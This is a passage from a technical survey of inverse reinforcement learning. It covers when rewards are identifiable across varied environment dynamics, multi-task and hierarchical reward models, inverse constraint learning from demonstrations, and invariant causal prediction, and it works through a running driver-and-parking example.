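Shaping produces the driver in the second row, and the observer can tell her from the first driver only in the second town. If the observer sees her turn left 12% of the time there, right must be worth 2 more than left in that town. The values of the turn and the destination then add up to 4, and the turn is worth 2 less than the destination, so the turn is worth 1 and the destination 3.

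A second town where left also led home would not have helped. More generally, *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential under the first dynamics gives the same result as shaping it with another potential under the second.

### An observer who can build any town

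In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied the ideal case, in which the observer can choose any dynamics. They assumed that the demonstrator makes no mistakes and that her rewards depend on the state.

The procedure begins with a knockout tournament to find the best state. The observer pairs off the states and lets the demonstrator either stay in her current state or move to its partner. A single experiment covers all the pairs, so each experiment eliminates half the candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state. The observer then offers the demonstrator a choice in every remaining state between staying and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, a demonstrator who stays when α is 0.5 but gambles when α is 0.25 is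 in a state worth between 0.5 and 0.75. Further experiments keep halving this range, as in repeated IRL. About 20 experiments are enough for 100 states and a tolerance of 0.01, and the number grows as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the tolerance.

The scale from 0 to 1 is a convention, because the observer knows neither R nor λ and so cannot use them to set the unit. Amin and Singh also do not require their method to recognise an agent that is indifferent to everything.

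They also consider an observer who can only add walls to a maze. In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It may also like square y, though less, and y lies on that path. If the observer adds walls that put x at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that it values y and roughly how much. In their simulations, a 10 × 10 maze had one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one square. They therefore choose each new maze to guarantee the largest cut in the volume of rewards still possible, which takes only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

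### When two given towns are enough

Most observers have to take the towns they find. Cao and colleagues begin by working out exactly what one of them leaves open for a noisy demonstrator. Give each state s any number v(s) at all. The reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

then produces the observed policy π, and v(s) turns out to be the total she can expect from s. (T stands for the dynamics, and the sum runs over possible next states s′.) Setting v to zero everywhere describes a driver who never thinks beyond the next turn. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume a demonstrator like that.

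With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. The policy therefore leaves n unknowns in the reward, one v for each state.

A second set of dynamics adds n more unknowns, since the driver's prospects from each state may differ there, but it also adds n(k − 1) observations. Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant as long as the dynamics (or the discount factors) differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "enough" into something a computer can check. For each action a, write the two matrices

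[ I − γ₁T₁ₐ   I − γ₂T₂ₐ ]

side by side, where I is the identity matrix and T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities for that action in each town. Then stack the rows for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank is the number of independent equations, 2n is the number of unknown v's, and the one that stays unknown is the constant.

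Ordinary variation passes this test easily. Rolland and colleagues drew random dynamics 100 times, with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. In a grid of 100 squares, changing the chance of a random slip from 0.2 to 0.4 was enough. Two demonstrators in the same grid with different discount factors would also be enough, because a patient driver and an impatient one weigh the turn against the destination differently.

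But in one common case, no number of towns is enough. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward stays unidentifiable if the state includes an *exogenous* variable, one that evolves independently of the rest of the state and of the demonstrator's actions, such as rain. A driver who loves rainy days and one who hates them may make exactly the same turns everywhere, since neither can affect the weather. This gap in the observer's knowledge does no harm until a decision changes how much rain the driver gets, such as whether to move to a wetter city.

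### Predicting the third town

An observer who only wants to predict what the driver will do in some third town doesn't need to identify her reward fully. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward compatible with the first two towns gives optimal behaviour in the third exactly when watching her there would reveal nothing new. Equivalently, adding the third town's equations must raise the rank by exactly n.

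They tested this on a grid where the wind, an exogenous variable, pushes the agent around. The reward was never identifiable, but after four demonstrators with different wind patterns, a fifth added nothing, and the inferred reward produced the right policy under winds that none of them had faced. A model of a firm choosing its investments gave a similar result. The rank was 552, below the 799 needed for identification, but data from two economies with mild productivity shocks (0.02 and 0.04) were enough to predict the firm's choices when the shocks were 0.6.

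All of this assumes that the observer knows each policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the rank test can be badly misleading. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows this with a two-state example. The demonstrator receives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In the first environment, the next state is random whatever she does. In the second, one action in one state changes the odds by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but if β is tiny, her actions barely affect the next state in either environment, and the exact reverse of her reward fits her behaviour nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment, where actions do control the next state, an agent that follows the reversed reward falls short of the optimum by about 4.81,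 where the rewards alone can total at most 10.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Under any one set of dynamics, an observer cannot detect the changes to the reward that shaping produces there. Leaving aside constants, which are undetectable under all dynamics, the angle is measured between the undetectable changes in one town and those in the other. At a right angle, any change that is undetectable in one town shows up at full strength in the other. At a very narrow angle, it hardly shows in either, and the observer needs a great deal of data to notice it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the angle is wide enough, the inferred reward transfers to any dynamics, while a reward inferred from a single demonstrator transfers only to dynamics close to her own.

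Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the environment dynamics for each demonstration when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their method first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward, then requests each new demonstration where it would add the most information. They prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, while the other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal, so more demonstrations cannot reduce it.

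In one experiment, they learned from 100 demonstrations spread over ten unevenly varied sets of dynamics, each with 20 states, and tested the result on 1,000 unseen sets. The worst loss was 0.13 when they chose the dynamics actively from the start and 0.20 when they took them in turn. Inferring a reward from a single set of dynamics gave 0.24, which was worse than the 0.20 from copying the demonstrator's behaviour. The usual argument for IRL, that a learned reward transfers better than copied behaviour, therefore failed here for a reward learned from a single set of dynamics. In a set of 100 mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes, where every goal was walled off. The demonstrator wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that she valued all the ordinary squares equally.

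Extra demonstrators are a poor substitute for extra dynamics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators in one environment, each within a stated distance of optimal performance, and keeps only the rewards compatible with all of them. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and a reward that is the same everywhere remains in the set no matter how many demonstrators are added.

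### The economists' version

Economists ran into the same difficulty. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a statistical summary of behaviour under the old policy predicts behaviour under a new one poorly. Forecasters need quantities that stay the same when policy changes, such as preferences. The driver's liking for home is closer to such a quantity than the share of left turns at the church, which is the kind of summary Lucas distrusted.

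Dynamic discrete choice is the field that grew up around this problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews it alongside IRL and shows that the two fields' standard models yield the same choice probabilities. The models differ in where the noise in choices comes from. In IRL the demonstrator randomises, whereas in dynamic discrete choice the decision maker always picks what is best for her, given circumstances that the observer can't see.

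Their example of the method is Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that there is little record of what Danes do when the tax falls. Economists inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would raise revenue, cut carbon emissions and leave most citizens better off.

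The two-town example relies on what econometricians call an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that something which affects a person's prospects does not enter her reward. The road layout changes where a left turn leads, but we assume it does not change how much the driver enjoys turning left or being at home. This could be false if, for example, the second town frightens her and she wants to be at home more than she did in the first. We would then attribute the difference to the wrong cause if we used the arithmetic that gave 1 and 3.

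Economists who have only one set of dynamics often make assumptions about the reward instead of using a second set. Some choose an *anchor action*, whose reward they treat as known in every state. This supplies n numbers, exactly as many as the policy leaves undetermined. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction in which the researchers used giving up on the story as the anchor and assumed its reward was zero. Another option is to assume that rewards depend on a few known features. In the investment model, three features from the firm's accounts were enough for Rolland and colleagues to recover the reward exactly, despite the exogenous shocks.

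Machine-learning researchers make their own version of this assumption, that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. Adversarial IRL, a method from 2018, learns such a reward together with a separate potential that absorbs the effects of shaping. If the assumption holds and the dynamics are deterministic, the method recovers the reward up to a constant. Rawat and Rust describe its best-known demonstration, which used a simulated four-legged ant. With two of the ant's legs disabled, a policy from a rival imitation method failed completely, but an ant trained from scratch on the inferred reward learned to crawl.

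Rawat and Rust warn that assumptions like the anchor are far from harmless. A model with the wrong anchor still fits every observed choice perfectly, but its predictions for a new policy may be wrong. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the anchor is right. Experiments provide better evidence, and Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which a model estimated only on the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits, as with the firm facing larger shocks, so an observer can sometimes trust a forecast without knowing whether the reward behind it is right.

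### If the errand changes as well

Varying the dynamics recovers Y as a whole. If an observer watches a driver on her way home in two towns, the observer can infer that she wants to be at home, but not whether she always wants that or only after work. The method finds what stays the same across towns, which may not stay the same across errands.

Suppose that she is going home in the first town and to the market in the second. The observer, who assumes a single reward, may get a warning that no such reward fits both policies. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward compatible with both is either unique up to a constant or doesn't exist. A mismatch is more likely to show when there are more actions. With 18 states and five actions there are 90 equations. Finding the v's uses 35 of them, which leaves 55 as checks. With two actions per state, only one check remains. At the church, the observer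 would see her turn left in both towns and conclude that she likes turning left.

### Many tasks with a shared prior

To divide Y itself, the observer needs an assumption about how task goals vary. *Hierarchical* models make it explicit. For a single feature, such as boxing in a neighbour, the simplest version is:

- θ comes from a broad prior distribution, since the observer knows little about it in advance.
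- In each task i, the task goal Rᵢ comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation τ.
- The total reward is Yᵢ = θ + Rᵢ.
- The observed behaviour Dᵢ follows from Yᵢ by noisy choice.

Bayes' rule then runs the story backwards. After K tasks,

p(θ, τ, Y₁, …, Y_K | D₁, …, D_K) ∝ p(θ, τ) × ∏ p(Yᵢ | θ, τ) p(Dᵢ | Yᵢ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and ∏ multiplies over the tasks. With many features, θ and Rᵢ become lists and τ becomes a table of how the features vary together. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf introduced models of this family in *Bayesian Multitask Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), for one demonstrator with several tasks or several demonstrators with one.

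The mean of 0 lets us choose between the rows of the first table. Moving c from every R into θ now makes an explanation less likely, because it pushes the task goals away from zero. For totals of −2, −1 and −3, the best estimate of θ is their average, −2, with task goals of 0, 1 and −1. A scrupulous driver under enormous pressure becomes a very unlikely explanation, since it requires three large task goals in the same direction.

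The model also helps when there is little evidence about a task. Suppose a few observations of the driver's fourth errand suggest that boxing someone in is worth 0 to her this time, give or take 1. Across her errands, this value varies by about 1 around −2. The two sources are equally reliable, so the model's estimate is halfway between them, at −1. More observations of the fourth errand would move the estimate towards whatever they showed.

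The number of tasks matters more for estimating θ than the hours spent watching. Even if the observer knew every Yᵢ exactly, the average of K of them would have a standard error of τ/√K, which is 0.58 for three errands and 0.2 for 25. Following her all day on the same three errands would not bring the error below 0.58.

#### A value, or an average errand?

The estimate is accurate only if task goals average zero. Suppose the driver's true θ is −3, but she tends to be in a hurry, so her errands favour the tight space by 1 on average. The estimate will then settle on −2, and more errands of the same kind will only reduce the uncertainty around that wrong value. If the observer uses only her errands from a quiet August, when they favour the tight space by 0.2 on average, the estimate moves to −2.8, although she cares about her neighbours as much as before.

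So θ in the model is the lasting value plus the average task goal. It depends on which tasks are in the sample, and it equals the lasting value only if the task goals cancel out. An experimenter who sets the tasks can make them cancel by rewarding the tight space as often as the roomy one. An observer of everyday life can compare different mixes of errands. If θ changes from one mix to another, some of it comes from the task goals in the mix. If θ stays the same, it may still include a goal that every errand shares, such as arriving. No prior can separate that goal from a lasting value unless the data include an errand that lacks the goal.

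The same caution applies when the tasks share one set of dynamics. Shaping then leaves each Yᵢ uncertain, so their average is uncertain too. The prior will still produce an answer, but other rewards may fit the behaviour equally well.

#### Learned starting points and shared features

Later work kept the idea of a shared part but changed what the tasks share. Gleave and Habryka (2018) brought the multi-task problem into the maximum-entropy framework, the standard noisy-choice version of IRL. In such a framework, a penalty on the distance between each task's reward and a common one can replace the bell curve. *Meta-learning* moves further from θ. In *Basis for Intentions*, Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) describe work by Gleave and Habryka and by Xu and colleagues (2019) that trains on past IRL problems to adapt quickly to a new one. This training carries over whatever makes the adaptation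 quick, which may not be a lasting value. For example, a good starting point for learning about a driver's errands may lie midway between several of them and describe nothing she ever wants.

Abdulhai and colleagues' own method, BASIS, shares a set of features φ instead. The reward in task i is

rᵢ(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · wᵢ,

where the features are the same in every task and the weights wᵢ are not. The method first practises by ordinary reinforcement learning on many tasks with known rewards, all with the same states and dynamics. A neural network learns φ along with the *successor features* ψ, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect from then on. The long-run value of an action is then ψ · wᵢ. When a demonstrator with an unknown goal appears, the method starts from the learned ψ and mainly has to find a short list of weights.

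In tests in a grid world, on a simulated highway and at a simulated roundabout, BASIS inferred the demonstrator's reward accurately from fewer than 100 trajectories. It was up to ten times as accurate as leading methods that pre-train on inverse reinforcement learning problems, and it earned up to 15 times as much true reward as leading imitation methods.

That is strong evidence that earlier tasks help an observer work out a new goal, but it is not evidence about lasting values, because the shared features are only a vocabulary for stating goals. "Blocks a neighbour" may be one of the features, but whether a driver gives it the same weight on every errand depends on the wᵢ, which BASIS fits afresh each time. The features also aren't unique, since mixing them and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves every reward unchanged. The designers set the practice tasks without involving a demonstrator,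 so φ reflects what somebody could want on that highway, not what any particular driver does want.

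## Learning limits that hold in every task

The methods in the last two sections treat θ as something the driver adds to R and trades off against it. But people also carry limits from one task to the next that they don't trade off at all. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a friend in your kitchen. Whether you ask her to make toast or clean the dishes, you would be surprised if she broke your plates. A household robot should respect the same limit in every chore, but its owner may well forget to specify it. *Inverse constraint learning* is meant to infer such limits from demonstrations.

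In task k, the demonstrator chooses the policy π that makes

J(π, Rₖ) as large as possible, subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ.

Here J(π, f) is her expected total of f under π, c is a cost attached to states or actions, and δ is the amount of cost she tolerates. The task goal Rₖ changes from task to task, but c does not. If δ is zero and c is positive only for forbidden states, the limit is a prohibition. A larger δ makes it a budget, such as a maximum number of parking fines a year.

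### Why a limit is not just a large penalty

A computer can find the best policy under a limit by turning the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ. It trains a policy on R − λc, raises λ if the policy breaks the limit, lowers λ (though never below zero) if there is room to spare, and repeats. The final λ depends on the task. In the parking example, let c be 1 for boxing in a neighbour:

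| Street | Tight space | Roomy space | Penalty at which the limit just holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roomy space by the door | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| First street | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Second street | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Late for a birth | 50 | 3 | 47 |

A driver who weighs her neighbours' convenience at θ = −3 has the same penalty in every row, so she takes the tight space in the last one. A driver under a constraint acts as if the penalty in each row were whatever keeps her within the limit. In the top row it is zero, because she wouldn't take the tight space even without the limit. This is an example of *complementary slackness*, the rule that a limit's multiplier (here λ) is zero wherever the limit doesn't bind.

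### Reward that the demonstrator passed up

Suppose the driver takes nine minutes to reach the station, although a route through a school car park would take six. The observer knows the roads and knows the driver wants to save time. If she drives optimally and the quicker route breaks none of the rules the observer knows, there must be another rule against it.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, used this inference to learn limits shared across tasks. Each demonstration shows that every state on the chosen route is safe, and that every route that would have been better for the task contains at least one forbidden state. A better route may pass through twenty states, and any of them could be forbidden, so they also looked at routes that differ from the demonstrated one only over a short stretch. If replacing a single state would have improved the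 route, the replacement is forbidden.

One example used a grid of 25 squares with a hidden U-shaped forbidden region, chosen from about 33.6 million possible regions. Four demonstrations cut the number of candidates to 256 when the observer used only the routes taken, and to 3 when the observer also used the more efficient routes passed up. The last three candidates differ only in two squares, at least one of which is forbidden. No further task could identify the correct candidate, because no more efficient route passes through only one of those squares.

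The method tests each square by assuming it is safe and checking whether any candidate region still fits the evidence. If none does, the square is certainly forbidden. Chou and colleagues prove that this test can identify only the outer edge of a forbidden region, to a depth of one step. A route to the middle of a lake has to cross the shore first, so the shore alone could explain why the driver avoids that route.

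The inference also depends on how well the demonstrator performs. When Chou and colleagues used human drivers in a simulator, they treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the human's. Between 90% and 100%, the probability that it was unsafe fell steadily to zero. The errors were larger than in any of their other experiments.

A mistake about R is harder to allow for. If the driver avoids the motorway because she enjoys the coast road, an observer who thinks she cares only about time will infer that motorways are forbidden. Varied tasks can correct this error. If she takes the motorway when she has a plane to catch, that one trip is enough to rule out the prohibition.

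### From one task to many

Searching through all the cheaper routes is impractical for a robot with many joints that moves for a thousand steps. Kim and colleagues replace the search with a game between two programs, one that trains policies and one that proposes constraints:

1. Keep only the candidate constraints that the demonstrations satisfy in every task, and start with any of them.
2. For each task, train a policy that earns as much of Rₖ as it can under the current constraint, with a separate weight λₖ for each task.
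3. Choose the constraint that gives the trained policies the highest cost compared with the demonstrators' policies, counting all rounds so far.
4. Repeat, then keep the constraint that works best on validation data.

In the first round, a trained policy might cut through the school car park. The second program then searches for a penalty that applies to the car park but not to the driver's own routes, so in the next round the policy has to go another way.

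For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, at least one of the proposed constraints leads to a policy that gets as much reward as the demonstrator and violates the true constraint only slightly more than she does. The proof assumes that she is safe, but not that she is optimal. The guarantee covers behaviour in that task, so the proposed constraint itself may still be badly wrong.

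With one task, the method usually forbids too much. Training normally keeps the policy somewhat random, so it sometimes visits every place it can reach. The second program can then widen the gap in step 3 by penalizing every place the demonstrator did not visit. If the observer has seen only the driver's trip home from work, the resulting constraint fits that trip perfectly but forbids the hospital, the beach and every street off her usual route, which makes any other errand impossible.

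A trip to the hospital removes that constraint in step 1, because the driver would have broken it. Other errands remove constraints on other streets. Only the places she avoids on every errand stay forbidden, and the evidence is strongest for those where driving through would have been quicker.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged ant in a maze, with ten different goals. The ant could walk through walls but incurred a penalty for doing so, and the learner had to infer the walls' locations from demonstrations. A constraint learned from one task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking the highest value at each point, also failed. A single constraint learned from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze, and the trained policies matched the demonstrators'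 reward and safety after one round.

In two other experiments, one task was enough. The ant had to stay on one side of a line or below a speed limit, and the learner saw 20 demonstrations:

| Method | Limit | Error in the learned limit | Reward compared with demonstrator | Cost of violations compared with demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, round 10 | Line | 0.000 | 72 more | 134 less |
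| Chou and colleagues, adapted | Line | 0.311 | 385 less | 1,958 more |
| Kim and colleagues, round 10 | Speed | 0.006 | 47 more | 22 more |
| Chou and colleagues, adapted | Speed | 0.246 | 28 more | 135 more |

One task was enough here because the researchers told the learner to look for a limit that was a linear function of the ant's position or speed. That assumption narrowed down the possible limits, as varied tasks did in the maze. The comparison with the earlier method is also not entirely direct, since Kim and colleagues had to replace its search through routes with ordinary policy training.

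### How many tasks are enough?

Kim and colleagues also ask when demonstrations would determine the limit completely. We can describe a policy by the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, so in a world with 100 squares and four moves, a policy is a point with 400 coordinates. The limit is a flat surface that separates the allowed points from the forbidden ones. Two points determine a line in two dimensions and three points determine a plane in three dimensions, so determining the surface in 400 dimensions takes 400 points on it.

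Their lemma therefore requires as many distinct optimal policies as there are state-action pairs. No policy may be a mixture of the others, and each must reach the limit in a task where the demonstrator could have earned more by crossing it. A policy that stays well clear of the limit is a point away from the surface, so it doesn't help locate the surface. Even in this tiny world, the observer would need hundreds of different tasks of this kind.

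The lemma's claim that c is then unique up to scale is slightly too strong. The lemma identifies c by requiring the total cost to be the same for all these policies. Shares of time always add up to 1, so a constant cost also meets this requirement, as does any shaping term of the kind that hid the driver's reward in the first section. At best, the demonstrations determine which policies are allowed under the dynamics the demonstrators faced.

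Kim and colleagues consider full identification too ambitious and prove a weaker result for new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. With enough tasks, the learned constraint leads to policies that are, on average, nearly as rewarding and safe as the demonstrators'. The number of tasks needed grows slowly with the number of candidate constraints but quickly with precision, so a tolerance ten times finer takes about a hundred times as many tasks. Because the guarantee is an average, it offers little protection in a rare task where violating the constraint is unusually rewarding.

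### When the observer doesn't know the rewards

These methods require the observer to know R, since otherwise the observer can't tell what the demonstrator passed up. The same is true of *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which applies the multi-task game to safety filters for robots.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, do not need this knowledge because they use only what the demonstrators did. Suppose one safe driver uses the bus lane for 10% of her journey and another for 30%. If the limit caps the expected total, a driver who tosses a coin to choose between their policies is also within the limit, because he uses the lane for 20% of his journey on average. The method describes each demonstration by its totals on a list of features,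 and allows any policy whose totals equal a weighted average of the demonstrated ones.

Every policy in this set is safe if the demonstrations were safe. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe. For any policy outside the original set, some combination of task rewards and limits fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy.

Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted in this way replays old behaviour and may do very badly on a new task. That is true if the features record every state and action, but with coarser features, a policy that nobody demonstrated can also count as safe. In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues learned limits from cars that turned left or right at a crossing, then rewarded the learner for going straight. The learner stayed safe, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned a high reward. Sometimes the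 search found no policy in the safe set, and the car defaulted to standing still before the crossing.

Lindner and colleagues compared this with ordinary IRL methods that learn a shared penalty. Cars trained with these methods mostly avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to others, and these violations became much more common when the task reward changed. They suggest that the penalty was no longer the right size, as we would expect from the parking table. In grid worlds, even the IRL method that knew the true task rewards failed to learn safe policies.

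#### Can one penalty stand in for a limit?

Lindner and colleagues prove that a shared penalty may not exist. Suppose a permit lets the driver use each of two streets at most half the time, so she has to split her parking evenly between them. In the first task, both streets are worth 1 to her. In the second, street A is worth 0 and street B is worth 1. If a penalty replaced the permit rule, she would split her parking only if the streets were equally good after the penalty. The first task therefore needs the same penalty on both streets, while the second needs a penalty on B that is 1 larger than the penalty on A, so no single penalty works for both tasks.

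Kim and colleagues reply that the result doesn't apply to their method, because λ can differ between tasks. They are right in this example. If street B has a cost of 1, and λ is 0 in the first task and 1 in the second, the two streets are equally good in both tasks. But a third task in which A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 would need a penalty on A, and changing λ can't move the cost from one street to the other. The permit contains two limits, one for each street, so the learner needs two costs. The problem is milder for outright prohibitions, because one penalty can work in every task if it is larger than any reward available in a task.

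#### Different people, same limits

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, 2026) try to infer the shared limits and the individual rewards together. Their data come from several types of demonstrator, but the types are not labeled. The method estimates which type produced each route and fits a reward to each type. It then marks an unvisited square as forbidden if doing so makes the observed routes sufficiently more likely, and repeats these steps.

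The method was tested on small grids where one type of walker liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. From 20 routes, it learned both preferences and identified the water squares. Its average squared error on a 25-square grid was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume all demonstrators are alike.

Separating the types explains little of that improvement. When Shah and colleagues ran their method with only one type, the error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two. The method also marked some harmless squares as forbidden because neither type of walker had visited them. The observer must choose the number of types in advance, and the method handles only absolute prohibitions.

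### Limits that depend on the vehicle

A learned constraint can be correct in every task and still not be the limit that the demonstrator has in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver crossing a forest who wants to avoid hitting trees. She never hits one, and she never drives towards one too fast to stop or swerve in time. From safe demonstrations alone, an observer can't tell states where she has hit a tree from states where she is bound to hit one. Qadri and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions, constraint learning recovers every state from which a collision is inevitable.

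This larger set depends on the vehicle. The multi-task method learned from about 200 demonstrations of a simulated car steering round a circular obstacle. For an agile car, the learned region closely matched the obstacle, and for a clumsy one it was noticeably larger. A constraint learned from the agile car would transfer well to the clumsy one, because a planner can compute when the clumsy car needs to turn. A constraint learned from the clumsy car would make the agile car avoid places where it is safe.

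More errands in the same car don't help, because they all share its brakes and steering. Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from several vehicles and keeping only the states forbidden for all of them. The second town in the previous section served the same purpose.

### Limits that no task tests

Suppose the driver would never drive across a cemetery, but none of her errands would be quicker that way. She then takes the same routes as a driver without this limit. The limit never binds, so its multiplier is zero on every errand, and even a thousand more errands of the same kind would give no evidence of it.

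The observer's conclusion about the cemetery then depends on the method. Chou and colleagues' guaranteed list leaves the cemetery out. Lindner and colleagues' safe set excludes driving across it if the features record location, but also excludes every harmless street where no demonstrator has been. In the multi-task game, the result depends on whether the trained policies enter it. An observer can reasonably prefer the cautious answer, but that answer isn't evidence about the driver.

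The remedy is to look for tasks that would tempt her to cross the limit. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) do this for robots in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*. Their method maintains a range of estimates of where the limit lies and finds the point on the boundary where the uncertainty is greatest. The next demonstration is then given a start and a goal that should make the best route reach the limit there. In tests that included a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm, this gave more accurate limits than choosing starts and goals at random.

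Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, extract more information from the rewards that demonstrators passed up. Their method learns a model of how the robot moves from the demonstrations, then uses it to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward. Because the demonstrator didn't choose that behaviour, the method treats it as a synthetic example of something forbidden. An earlier method needed recordings of real behaviour that might have broken the limit. In simulated robot control tasks, the new method learned safer behaviour than existing methods that also work from fixed data. But it can't learn that the cemetery is off limits either, because the driver would have gained nothing by driving across it.

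The size of the temptation also matters, as it did in the first parking example. If the driver ever knowingly takes a tight space, the observer can rule out an absolute prohibition. If she never does, the observer learns only that any temptation that would make her take one must be at least as large as the largest she has refused, no matter how many smaller ones she has also turned down.

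## How invariance across datasets is used to find causes

The methods so far all assume a demonstrator who pursues a reward. Statisticians have a way of comparing datasets without this assumption. They look for relations between measured quantities that stay the same across datasets, because a relation that holds under many changes is more likely to be causal. Researchers later applied this idea to rewards, but it is easiest to follow in ordinary prediction problems, where its limits are also best understood.

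Suppose an observer wants to predict how long the driver will walk from her car to her destination, using either the distance from the destination to the nearest free space or the walking time that her phone records. Both predict the walk well, but the distance is a cause of the walk's length and the phone's reading is an effect. Her walk would change if the council moved the parking bays, but not if somebody tampered with the phone.

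The principle is that an outcome's relation to its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change, as long as nothing changes how those causes produce it. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen connect this principle to what the economist Trygve Haavelmo called autonomy in 1944. Lucas's later warning about economic forecasts relied on much the same idea.

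The causes must be direct. Market days lengthen the walk by pushing the free spaces further away, but they hardly matter in a town with plenty of parking, so the relation between market days and walking differs from town to town. The set of causes must also be complete. Suppose the driver takes the long way round when the sun is out, and in a seaside town parking is also scarce on sunny days. An observer who ignores the weather will then find that distance has a larger effect at the seaside than inland, although the driver responds to distance in the same way in both places.

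### Two towns and two clues

In these methods, a *setting* is one source of data, such as a town, a period or a task. (The papers call it an environment.) Here the settings are two towns. We measure everything in minutes, as a difference from that town's average:

- The distance D to the nearest free space has a variance of 1 in the first town and 3 in the second.
- The walk is D plus a random detour with a variance of 1 in both towns.
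- The phone's reading P is the walk plus an error. The error has a variance of 1 in the first town and 4 in the second, where tall buildings block the signal.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the same chain of cause, outcome and effect with different numbers. The table gives the best linear prediction of the walk from each set of clues, with its average squared error in brackets.

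| Clues | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (2.00) | 0 (4.00) |
| Distance | 1.00 D (1.00) | 1.00 D (1.00) |
| Phone | 0.67 P (0.67) | 0.50 P (2.00) |
| Both | 0.50 D + 0.50 P (0.50) | 0.80 D + 0.20 P (0.80) |

Only the second row is the same in both towns. It is an *invariant relation*, and it uses exactly the direct cause.

The usual way to train a predictor is to pool all the data and minimise the average error, which is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). With equal amounts of data from each town, ERM gives 0.71 D + 0.29 P. The error of this predictor is 0.59 in the first town and 0.84 in the second, compared with 1 in both for the distance alone. In a third town, where the driver parks underground and the phone's error has a variance of 25, the ERM predictor's error rises to 2.55, while that of the distance alone is still 1. Using only the invariant relation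 therefore sacrifices some accuracy in familiar places to protect against larger errors in new ones.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turned the principle into a procedure, *invariant causal prediction* (ICP), for finding the causes when nobody knows which clues they are.

1. List every subset of the candidate predictors, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether a single regression equation, with errors that follow the same distribution, fits every setting. Discard the subset if the test rejects this.
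3. Report the predictors that appear in all the remaining subsets.

The test has two versions. The first fits the regression to all but one setting, then checks whether its errors in the remaining setting are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster, fits one regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of its errors across settings.

The last step matters because several subsets can pass. Which ones do depends on what differs between the towns:

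| What differs | Subsets that pass | ICP's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distances and phone errors | {distance} | distance |
| Distances only | {distance}, {distance, phone} | distance |
| Phone errors only | {}, {distance} | nothing |

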